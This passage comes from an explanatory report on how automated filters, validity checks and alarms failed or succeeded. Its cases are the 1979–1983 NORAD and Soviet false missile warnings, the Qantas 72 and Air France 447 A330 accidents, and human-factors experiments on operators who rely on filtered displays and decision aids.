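| Shortly after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
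| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The data for their display bypassed the multiplexer, so it never showed the false counts. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that officers recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater give their reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Only the first would have helped on 9 November, when the same coherent picture appeared everywhere. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every post, the officers would again have depended on the direct sensor feeds.

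Those feeds were less useful for checking warnings of land-based missiles. The northern early-warning radars sent their data only to NORAD, so SAC could not use it to check the warning of 2,020 missiles. SAC had to rely on the satellites, which should have detected so many launches, and on what NORAD reported by telephone.

### Why error checking did not catch it

GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. No program traced a message through its preparation to make sure that the output matched the input.

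A check further along the line can miss this kind of error. As a simplified example, suppose each message carries the sum of its digits, and the receiver rejects any message whose digits do not add up to that sum. If the multiplexer changes 000 to 200 before the sender calculates the sum, the message goes out with a sum of 2 and passes. If the sender calculates the sum from the original 000, the message carries a sum of 0 and the receiver rejects it. NORAD later added a cyclic redundancy check, a stronger version that uses the remainder from a division instead of a sum, and software to trace each message from input to transmission.

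A small fault produced a warning of missile attack because the line-check message had a field for missiles. Without that field, the fault would have garbled the message, and someone would have called a technician.

### Waiting for the fault to return

The day after the 3 June alert, a White House fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980) blamed technical problems in the computer system but described the exact cause as "as yet undetermined". The sensors and the main computer showed no sign of the error, and the posts had received different numbers, which suggested a fault in the equipment between the main computer and the lines.

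An intermittent fault may disappear after an engineer replaces a part or switches to a backup, even if that part was not the cause. This fault appeared three times between 28 May and 6 June, on average four and a half days apart. If an unrepaired fault occurs at random at that rate, there is a 64% chance of two days without a recurrence. Engineers would need about 13 days without one before the chance of such a gap fell to 5%.

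NORAD therefore tried to reproduce the fault. According to Budura's NORAD briefing paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), staff analysed the data recordings, installed a software trap to catch the error, and restored all the computers to their 3 June configuration. The false counts returned on the afternoon of 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the new data as almost identical to the 3 June data.

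Brown told Carter that the trap neither identified the error immediately nor stopped the false data from going out. The computers were still connected to the other command posts, and SAC sent its crews to their bombers again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. Keeping the configuration running gave the engineers their best evidence, but they had no separate test system, so they had to collect it from a live nuclear warning network.

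After the problem recurred, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoided the multiplexer but lacked some displays for assessing an attack in detail. By mid-June a Pentagon task force believed, but was not completely certain, that a 46-cent chip was the cause. In July Brown reported, in a sentence that Carter annotated with an exclamation mark, that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again under test.

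This is hard to reconcile with the Senate report's statement that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June. The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts may have failed, which is plausible because a chip can malfunction in a running system and still pass every bench test. Four separate examinations of the chip, including one by Texas Instruments, ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. One of them, by the contractor Ford Aerospace with NORAD's engineers, concluded that the chip had caused the June alerts. The evidence that the chip was responsible is therefore good but partly circumstantial, and its failure remained unexplained. The next section covers a sensor fault on an airliner that investigators also never traced.

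### The repairs to the American system

Most of the repairs did not depend on knowing why the chip had failed. NORAD replaced the blank warnings with ordinary line-test messages. It gave its own staff a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. The command posts also kept a telephone conference permanently open, so that any of them could quickly tell the others that a display was false.

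SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, but under most conditions he now first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data. This made false alerts less likely but used time the crews would need in a real attack.

The largest change was the separate test site that NORAD had been refused before November 1979. It cost $16 million, had no physical or electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain, and began limited operation on 29 September 1980. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months. Engineers could now simulate an attack or provoke a fault without alerting bomber crews. GAO testified to Congress in 1985, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events had continued.

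### The Oko alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had entered service only in December 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at their command centre south-west of Moscow when an algorithm reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff.

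The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising rocket would stand out against dark space. The usual explanation for the false warning is that sunlight reflected from high clouds resembled rocket flames in the sensor data. Podvig reports more cautiously that an investigating commission blamed the software for processing the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. This finding comes from a Soviet general's published recollections.

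Petrov later recalled that the system had given the alert its highest reliability rating. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Neither the rating nor the checks provided much evidence about whether missiles were coming, because the rating came from the same satellite data as the alarm, and a computer that is working properly can still mistake sunlight for a launch.

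The crew could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which showed no launch. This was a better check because it bypassed the algorithm, but it still depended on the satellite. The empty picture was evidence against a launch only to the extent that the operators could have seen a real rocket in the same light.

Petrov reported a false alarm. His reasons, like much of the minute-by-minute story, come from interviews he gave years later. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and that a new system with a record of false alarms did not deserve much trust. Physics Today gives the number of reported missiles as five and adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could have detected missiles only some minutes later, so it would also have shown nothing at that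 point in a real attack.

His reasoning relied mainly on what he knew before the alarm sounded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and that the system was certain to detect an attack but also raised a false alarm one night in 100. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be only about one in 1,000. In a crisis that made an attack a hundred times more likely, it would be about one in 11. The American officers had a much better basis for their judgement because they could check sensors that the fault had not affected.

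Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war "somewhat exaggerated", although popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing one. He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as real, and he thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's report. Even if they had believed it, the next step would have been a preliminary command that made a launch possible but did not order one. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. On this view, this delay protected against a false alarm at least as well as one officer's judgement did.

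### How reliable were the people?

After the June alerts, Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater likewise held that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly evaluated the machines' errors. The well-known cases in which people caught a false alert are too few to support that much confidence, since reviewers who failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of getting three in a row right.

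A Soviet incident in the mid-1970s provides a larger sample. A technical malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the mistake, and the other put its unit on alert. A failure rate of about one in thirty is good for most purposes but poor for a safeguard against nuclear war.

The circumstances were also favourable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alerts, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, according to the National Security Archive's summary. He also objects that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the fault lay in how they had designed and run the system.

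All these cases tested only whether people could reject a false warning, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. On 3 June the officers decided within two or three minutes that the data was false, but the incident took 32 minutes to close, which is slightly longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive.

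## Sensor-checking software in airliners: Qantas 72 and Air France 447

The false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 went to people, who rejected them in time. On 7 October 2008, false data from one sensor unit went straight to the flight controls of Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, and the aircraft dived before its pilots could intervene. On 1 June 2009 another A330, Air France flight 447, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and falling, because the software had classed the data the warning relied on as invalid.

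Both accidents involved validity checks, which are layers that test whether a sensor reading is believable before later layers use it.

### Angle of attack and its three sensors

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the air flowing past it. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which the wing stalls: the airflow breaks away from it and lift drops sharply. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. Angle of attack differs from pitch, which is the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. An aircraft with its nose level can still be deeply stalled if it is falling, because the air then meets the wing from below. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2 or 3 degrees, but its pilots have no display showing the angle.

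The A330 measures its angle of attack with three small vanes on the forward fuselage that line up with the airflow. Each vane feeds its own air data unit, and each unit sends its readings to three primary flight-control computers. These computers move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. If the angle of attack gets too high, the computers automatically push the nose down.

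Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With three, the software can use the middle value, so one wildly wrong reading has no effect. The A330 used the middle value for most of its air data but not for angle of attack, because one vane is on the left of the aircraft and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the middle value wrong even if the left vane were correct.

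Airbus saw this common-cause error in December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares most of the A330's systems. The company rewrote the software, and the new version contained the flaw that caused the Qantas accident.

### A second spike at 1.2 seconds

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the accident, and the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) sets out the rewritten logic. Each primary computer checked the three readings 25 times a second, as follows:

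1. If a reading differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, the computer ignored that air data unit's readings for the rest of the flight.
2. While the readings agreed, the computer used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 suddenly differed too much from the middle value, the computer held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
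4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer took the current average once, with no comparison and no limit on the change, and then returned to step 2.

Step 4 accepted a reading without checking it because the computer needed a new value after 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old one while manoeuvring. By then, step 1 would have excluded a sensor with a lasting fault, and a brief spike would have passed. The designers had not considered that the same sensor might produce a second brief spike, present when the 1.2 seconds ended.

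On Qantas 72, the true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spikes from sensor 1 were 50.6 degrees. The computer averaged the two and got 26 degrees, which would mean a severe stall. Airbus's simulations reproduced the dive when this false value lasted about 0.4 seconds. The limit in step 2 was meant to stop sudden jumps, but this jump had already got through, so the limit slowed the return to the correct value. The computers kept pushing the nose down for about 1.8 seconds.

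Two protections acted together, one moving the elevators 4 degrees and the other 6, for a total of 10 degrees nose-down. The software would have switched off the first protection if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, so a spike above about 58 degrees would have caused a gentler dive.

The three primary computers all used the same algorithm, so having three did not prevent a second dive. Each computer had two channels that checked each other but sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. During the first dive, the results from the first computer's two channels disagreed, so elevator control passed to the second computer, which commanded another dive less than three minutes later. The system then switched to alternate law, a simpler mode that lacks one of the two protections. The resulting fault messages named the flight-control computers, which were working as designed, and drew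 the crew's attention away from the air data unit.

### What the Qantas crew could see

The unit began sending bad data at 12:40:26 local time, and the autopilot disconnected two seconds later. Over the next two minutes the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The speed and height on the captain's display fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. The captain correctly concluded that his display was unreliable and flew using the other instruments.

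This cross-check kept the bad data from misleading the captain, but it did not protect the aircraft, because the flight-control computers were still receiving that data. The crew had no warning that the controls were at risk. The air data unit also contained motion sensors. It had reported a fault in the motion-sensor half and marked that half's output as invalid, but it sent most of the false air data marked as valid. Switching off the air data half would have prevented the dive, but no message called for it, and the ATSB judged that few crews would have done so in the time available.

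At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its assigned altitude. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. More than 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

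### An altitude labelled as an angle

Investigators began with the spikes because the same few values kept recurring. The air data unit sends each measurement as a string of 32 bits, eight of which form a label that identifies the quantity. The bit that represents 32,768 feet in an altitude represents 45 degrees in an angle of attack, and the bit that represents 4,096 feet represents 5.625 degrees. An altitude of 37,000 feet sets both bits to 1, so if it is labelled as an angle of attack, it becomes 50.625 degrees, apart from smaller bits that the flight recorder did not keep. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet, and the spikes recorded at both dives were 50.625 degrees.

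The match was less consistent for later angle-of-attack spikes. The best evidence was that 88% of the false values for Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) matched the altitude at that moment. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably been attaching one quantity's label to another's value.

The unit's own checks missed the false messages because they were correctly formed, which is much the same reason that error checking missed the faulty NORAD chip in 1980. The unit tested whether each value was in range before the processor attached the label, and 50.6 degrees was within the permitted range anyway. After labelling, the unit added a bit for detecting transmission errors, which could show only that the mislabelled message had arrived intact.

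Investigators never found what triggered the fault. The unit worked normally after a restart, passed extensive tests, and had stored no fault messages from the flight. Investigators considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. Signals from a naval radio station near Learmonth, which attracted public interest as a possible source of interference, were far weaker than those the unit had withstood in tests. The remaining possibility was that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Investigators could not confirm or rule this out from the evidence, and testing the affected units at a suitable facility was not practical.

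The fault had occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit, in September 2006 and on Qantas 72. More than 8,000 units of this model were in service. If all were equally prone to the fault, the chance of two of the three events occurring in one unit would be about one in 2,700. This supports the investigators' view that the unit had a slight hardware weakness, though they could not identify the component responsible.

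### The case for the A330's checks

By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only known case in which false data from one unit had caused a dive. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. European rules allowed up to 10⁻⁷ for a failure of this severity, classed as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The algorithm therefore met the rules, though it missed Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹. One event is weak evidence, however, and the true rate could plausibly have been five times higher, which would have exceeded the European limit.

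The checks also rejected far more bad data than they let through. The flight recorder stored only one in every 16 angle-of-attack values, yet it captured at least 42 spikes on Qantas 72, while the aircraft dived only twice. In 2006 the same unit had produced false stall warnings for half an hour without disturbing the flight path. Without the checks, every spike of 50.6 degrees would have given the same false average of 26 degrees.

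Airbus had foreseen that a false high reading could force the nose down, but in its safety assessment it identified only one possible cause, two air data units failing together. Airbus knew that single spikes occurred on many flights, but neither it nor Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, had anticipated a long series of them. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by testing every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the switch from one mode to another. Such testing would be impractical for the whole flight-control system but reasonable for one small, safety-critical change.

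### Changes after Qantas 72

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots to switch off both halves of any unit that reported a motion-sensor fault. On 27 December 2008, the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. Its crew switched off the air data half within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

Airbus then rewrote the algorithm without the 1.2-second hold. The new version checks for oscillating readings and excludes the unit that produced them for the rest of the flight. Northrop Grumman tried adding a check that compared the labels and data the unit was meant to send with those it actually sent, but this interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks. The company instead strengthened an existing test so that the unit stops transmitting after fewer failures.

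The new flight-control software also prevents an excluded sensor from triggering false stall warnings. This is sensible as long as the other two sensors can still trigger a genuine warning. On Air France 447, a different validity rule excluded all three sensors.

### How Air France 447 stalled

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. The BEA, the French investigation agency, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

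The first fault on Air France 447 was in the airspeed data. An airliner measures airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Just after 2:10 a.m. Greenwich time, the measured speeds disagreed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted to alternate law, a mode without automatic stall protection. That protection, which had caused part of the dive on Qantas 72, might have saved this aircraft.

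It was reasonable for the software to stop using airspeeds that disagreed, but the pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude, for which they had little training (the next section covers the loss of skill under automation). AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* describes excessive roll inputs and a sharp nose-up input. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The airspeed on the left-hand display was invalid for only 29 seconds, so the original fault had largely cleared before the stall developed.

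The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51. AVweb reports that the pilots never mentioned it. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, and the horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface that holds longer-term changes in pitch, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The Flight Safety Foundation says the crew recognised that the airspeed readings were unreliable but did not carry out the checklist for that problem. They may have thought the warning was false, or taken the stalled aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast.

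### The 60-knot rule

At about 2:11:45 the warning stopped, although the stall was deepening. The software treated angle-of-attack data as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and without valid data it could not sound the warning. Below that speed an airliner is normally on the ground, where there may be too little airflow to align the vanes. Air France 447 was falling so steeply that little air entered its forward-facing probes, so the measured speed dropped below 60 knots while the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute.

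The rule reversed the usual meaning of the warning:

| Stage | Measured airspeed | Angle of attack | Data treated as | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | About 270 knots | 2 to 3° | Valid | Silent |
| Top of the climb | About 185 knots | 16° | Valid | Sounding |
| Deep stall | Below 60 knots | Above 35° | Invalid | Silent |
| Nose lowered | Above 60 knots | Lower, but still stalled | Valid | Sounding |

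About half a minute after the warning stopped, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot relying on the warning would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and that raising it would end the stall.

That reversal probably made recovery harder, but it did not cause the stall. The pilots had already held the nose up through 54 seconds of correct warning, and there is little sign that it ever guided their actions. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the official list of causes, which includes the inconsistent airspeeds and the "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The silence may have mattered more to the captain, who returned to the cockpit at about the moment the warning stopped and so lacked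 the clearest evidence of what was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The 60-knot rule was useful because unreliable vane readings could otherwise set off false stall warnings on the ground, and pilots who heard them often would learn to ignore real ones. The weakness was in how the next layer handled invalid data. Angle-of-attack data can show a stall, show normal flight or be unusable, but the warning could only sound or stay silent, and the software kept it silent when the data was unusable, just as it did in normal flight.

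One alternative would be to keep a stall warning sounding, once it has started in flight, until a valid reading shows that the stall has ended. This would have helped on Air France 447. But if all the sensors failed just after a false warning began, the alarm would never stop. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would avoid that problem but add to the load on an already overloaded crew.

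### Changes after Air France 447

The main equipment change was the replacement of the pitot probes. Airbus and Air France already knew that the model was deficient and had begun replacing it on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The European Aviation Safety Agency had studied the icing problem earlier and decided not to require the replacement, but made it compulsory later in 2009. The new probes make the initial icing fault less likely, but they do not change how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds.

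The investigators made 41 recommendations, including some on pilot training, equipment certification, and search and rescue. According to Flying's *the final chapter*, they called for better training, clearer alerts from the flight instruments, and a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. They could not order a change to the 60-knot rule.

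## Experiments on operators who work with filtered displays

Experimenters can give many people the same task with and without automation, and measure how many make a given mistake and how often the automation helps. Accident investigators rarely learn either, because they start with a failure.

### Dimming and deleting

St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested a filter with 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic simulation of naval air defence. The users watched a crowded airspace and took defensive action against aircraft that posed a significant threat. An algorithm continuously assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones, but removed none from the screen.

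Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with an ordinary display. It helped most with threats towards the edges of the display, and 25 of the 27 users preferred it. Users also spot-checked the algorithm's assessments. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats, and mainly changed where they looked first.

Operators can spot-check dimmed symbols only if those symbols stay visible. Suppose a display holds 50 aircraft, the algorithm dims 40 of them, and one of the dimmed aircraft is a real threat. An operator who checks ten dimmed aircraft at random has a 25% chance of finding the threat, and a 76% chance after five such rounds. If the software had deleted the 40 symbols instead, the chance would be zero.

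Dimming has the disadvantage of leaving the clutter on the display. In the two experiments in *Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design*, participants answered questions about maps of air traffic, weather and terrain, or of troops, roads and rivers on a battlefield. Their response times increased linearly with clutter. Highlighting the relevant data generally helped, but an interactive mode for decluttering the map had a drawback.

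That drawback counts against the popular compromise of hiding doubtful data and letting operators retrieve it. Operators must first suspect that something is missing, and retrieving it takes time. Gettysburg's crew would have had little time for this with missiles apparently approaching.

Whether to dim or delete therefore depends largely on how much data is left. If each extra symbol added a twentieth of a second to a search, 40 dimmed aircraft would add two seconds, but 10,000 clutter returns would add more than eight minutes. The early layers of a radar stack have to keep most of what they reject off the live screen, though they can store it, as the FAA's system did with the gyrocopter's echoes. Once a few dozen contacts remain, dimming is usually better, because it adds only seconds to a search and lets the operator correct the software.

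Dimming could still fail if people stopped checking. A crew that had used the algorithm for a year without catching a mistake might treat a faint symbol as if it weren't there. Software can reduce this risk by highlighting dimmed aircraft that change course or speed. In related experiments with a simplified naval task, people were poor at noticing changes on conventional displays and did significantly better when software detected the changes for them.

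### Cues that draw attention from something worse

A designer can also mark the important objects instead of fading the others. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) studied this for helmet-mounted displays, which overlay symbols on the wearer's view. Eight soldiers and eight civilians stood in a virtual-reality room that showed hilly terrain across 270 degrees. They looked for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines while monitoring information on the display.

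For half the targets, an arrow pointed in the right direction and turned into a frame once the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which the participants had little reason to expect. The experimenters had told them that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

The arrows helped people find the targets they expected, but also drew attention away from the nuclear device. Participants were more likely to detect expected targets than unexpected ones, whatever their priority. Yeh and her colleagues call this cognitive tunnelling. Even an arrow that correctly pointed to a target could do harm, because the participant overlooked a more important object.

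The position of the symbols made some difference. In one version, the arrow always stayed in the centre of the view. In the other, which was tied to the terrain, the arrow appeared at the edge of a 40-degree field and the frame then appeared over the target. People found the nuclear device more often with the second version, perhaps because it left the centre of their view clear. Later experiments with similar tasks again found that cues made people better at finding expected targets but worse at finding unexpected ones.

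The experiment had only 16 participants, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in the field. Still, the risk applies to any layer that ranks or highlights data.

In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 participants wear augmented-reality headsets and search a room of 48 objects for one they had just seen. One group received cues that were wrong in 17% of trials. The most effective type of cue was also the one people most often followed without checking the raw images. A designer who chose a cue by its average performance would therefore have picked the one whose errors people were least likely to catch.

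### Analysts who filter for themselves

Operators sometimes build the filter themselves. In 2001, Emily Patterson, Emilie Roth and David Woods reported a simulation in which ten professional intelligence analysts had to explain why the first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996. The subject was outside the analysts' expertise, and they worked under time pressure with a database of about 2,000 reports.

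The analysts narrowed their keyword searches until the number of results seemed manageable, then read a small part of what remained. Some missed important reports, and some repeated claims that later reports had corrected. They could tell from the number of results how much reading was left, but not whether the search had removed the best reports. An early account of an accident often looks as authoritative as the final inquiry, so an analyst who has only the early account has little reason to keep looking.

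This study of how experts work had no comparison group with a different search tool, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the filtering and how much from the deadline or the unfamiliar subject. It does suggest that people can choose a filter themselves and still not know what it has removed.

### An alarm and a person in series

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats an alarm and the person who answers it as two detectors. The alarm sounds when its measurement passes a threshold, and the person then looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance between misses and false alarms for the alarm alone. The paper shows mathematically that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the person together.

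The reason is that a person can reject a false alarm but usually cannot recover a threat that the alarm missed. Suppose that the alarm gives every contact a score. The scores of harmless contacts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of threats follow the same curve with an average of 2. The best threshold for the alarm alone is the score at which

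*likelihood ratio = (harmless contacts × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (threats × cost of a miss)*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that score is for a threat than for a harmless contact. If a person then confirms a share *h* of the real alarms and a share *f* of the false ones, the right-hand side is multiplied by *f*/*h*. A useful checker confirms a smaller share of false alarms than of real ones, so *f*/*h* is below 1 and the best threshold falls.

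All the numbers in the table are invented. Ten of the 1,000 contacts are threats. The penalty is 20 points for missing a threat and 1 point for responding to a harmless contact. The person confirms 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. The last column shows what happens if the person has time to check only 100 alarms, picked at random, and ignores the rest.

| Alarm threshold | Threats flagged | False alarms | Cost: alarm alone | Cost: person checks every alarm | Cost: person can check 100 |
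|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 5.8 | 36 | **120** | 94 | 94 |
| 1.32 | 7.5 | 92 | 142 | 66 | **66** |
| 0.67 | 9.1 | 249 | 267 | **52** | 143 |

A designer who tested the alarm alone would choose a setting of 1.80. If the person had unlimited time, 0.67 would be best, because the alarm would flag three more threats and the person would reject most of the extra false alarms. But if the person could check only 100 alarms, 0.67 would be the worst of the three settings for the person and alarm together. The best would be 1.32, which produces about as many alarms as the person can check. Sorkin and Woods likewise concluded that designers could make large gains by setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload.

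Their model also allows the alarm and the person to share errors, which makes the person's check less useful when both rely on the same misleading data. If the person has unlimited time but accepts half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, the best threshold in the example rises from 0.67 to 1.48, most of the way back to the alarm's own setting. Those who fired on the Tornado were in roughly this position, since their check and the software's label both relied on the aircraft's silent transponder.

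The threshold also affects how people behave, which the table doesn't include. In experiments, people who receive many false alarms become less willing to act on them. If the alarm often misses events, people stop relying on it to alert them and watch the raw data themselves, so they do worse at their other tasks. Some researchers have found these effects to be largely separate. Others have found that false alarms harm the task the alarm is meant to help with more than misses do, because people begin to ignore the alarm. A low threshold may therefore do more harm in practice than in the example.

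### From showing information to choosing actions

Some aids leave the response to the person, as an alarm does, while others recommend one. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared the two kinds in a simulation of military command, in which 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the information, and the other three recommended engagements in varying detail. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

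Correct advice from the aids shortened decision times. When an aid that was usually right gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more with the three aids that recommended engagements than with the one that organised information. When the aids were 60% reliable, wrong advice hurt performance with both kinds. Someone who has to compare the options may notice a figure that looks wrong, but a recommendation removes the need to compare them.

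In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked each experiment's conditions from less to more automated and compared the ranking with how well people performed. A condition ranked higher if its automation did more at one stage or extended to a later one, such as from analysing information to choosing an action.

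Their measure, Kendall's tau, is roughly the share of comparisons in which people did better with more automation minus the share in which they did worse. It runs from −1 to +1. For routine work the average was +0.51, so more automation usually helped. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. Situational awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), though four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found a rise. The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

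The pattern was sharper in the six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids for choosing an action. The average rose to +0.68 in routine work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the danger grows mainly when automation starts choosing actions, and that people should keep some control over that choice if a breakdown would be serious.

This conclusion is the most useful one for designers, but little evidence supports it. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how well people worked by hand after a breakdown, and Onnasch and one of her co-authors had worked on both. The −0.90 figure measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so it does not mean that people did 90% worse. The 2007 experiment makes the conclusion more plausible, because it found a similar difference when the aid gave bad advice without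 breaking down.

A breakdown is obvious, much like when Air France 447's autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. In the accidents at NORAD and Dhahran described earlier, the filters gave bad advice but kept running and showed nothing unusual, so nobody knew they needed to take over.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the slow loss of skill, which may have affected the Air France pilots. A participant who learns a task in the morning and loses the automation in the afternoon has hardly had time to forget the task, so a poor result probably reflects lost awareness of the situation or too little practice in the first place. A pilot who has done little manual flying at high altitude for years may have all three problems.

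### Students and experts

The main objection to the meta-analysis is that most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments that used other participants in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The results of those four experiments, again given as Kendall's tau, look quite different from the averages. A dash means that the experiment did not provide a result.

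| Participants | Routine work | By hand after a breakdown | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff outside their own specialty | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military staff in a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |

Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for it in complex work. They are right that the table does not support the trade-off, but it is also weak evidence against it, because only one of the four experiments measured what happened after a breakdown.

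They then ran a better test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator with four levels of automation. The crews' situational awareness rose with the level of automation, the opposite of the prediction. More automation did not significantly reduce their workload or harm their performance when the automation failed.

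Onnasch and several of her co-authors disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), citing, among other criticisms, problems with the measurements and too few data to detect an effect reliably. These criticisms plausibly explain why the experiment found no drop in performance when the automation failed, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. They are less convincing as an explanation for the large rise in awareness that the experiment did detect.

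Both sides could be right about different systems. Software that carries out a written procedure can help a crew follow events, because each completed step shows them where they are in the procedure. Software that discards radar echoes doesn't show operators each step as it works. The nuclear result is therefore encouraging for automation whose work people can see, but it offers little reassurance about this kind of filter.

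### Failures that come too often

Aids in laboratory experiments fail far more often than most systems in real use. The imperfect aids described above were wrong 17% to 40% of the time, whereas the air data fault behind the Qantas dive was extremely rare.

Experimenters have a practical reason to make aids fail often. If an aid failed once in 1,000 decisions, a participant who made 200 decisions would have an 18% chance of seeing a failure. Fifty-six such participants would see about 11 failures in total, too few to compare several designs.

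Frequent failures in experiments probably make people more careful than they would be at work. The first failure often matters most, because people tend to rely too heavily on automation that has long worked well. Each participant can experience only one first failure, so an average over many failures mostly reflects how people behave once they know the aid makes mistakes. Laboratory results may therefore understate automation bias.

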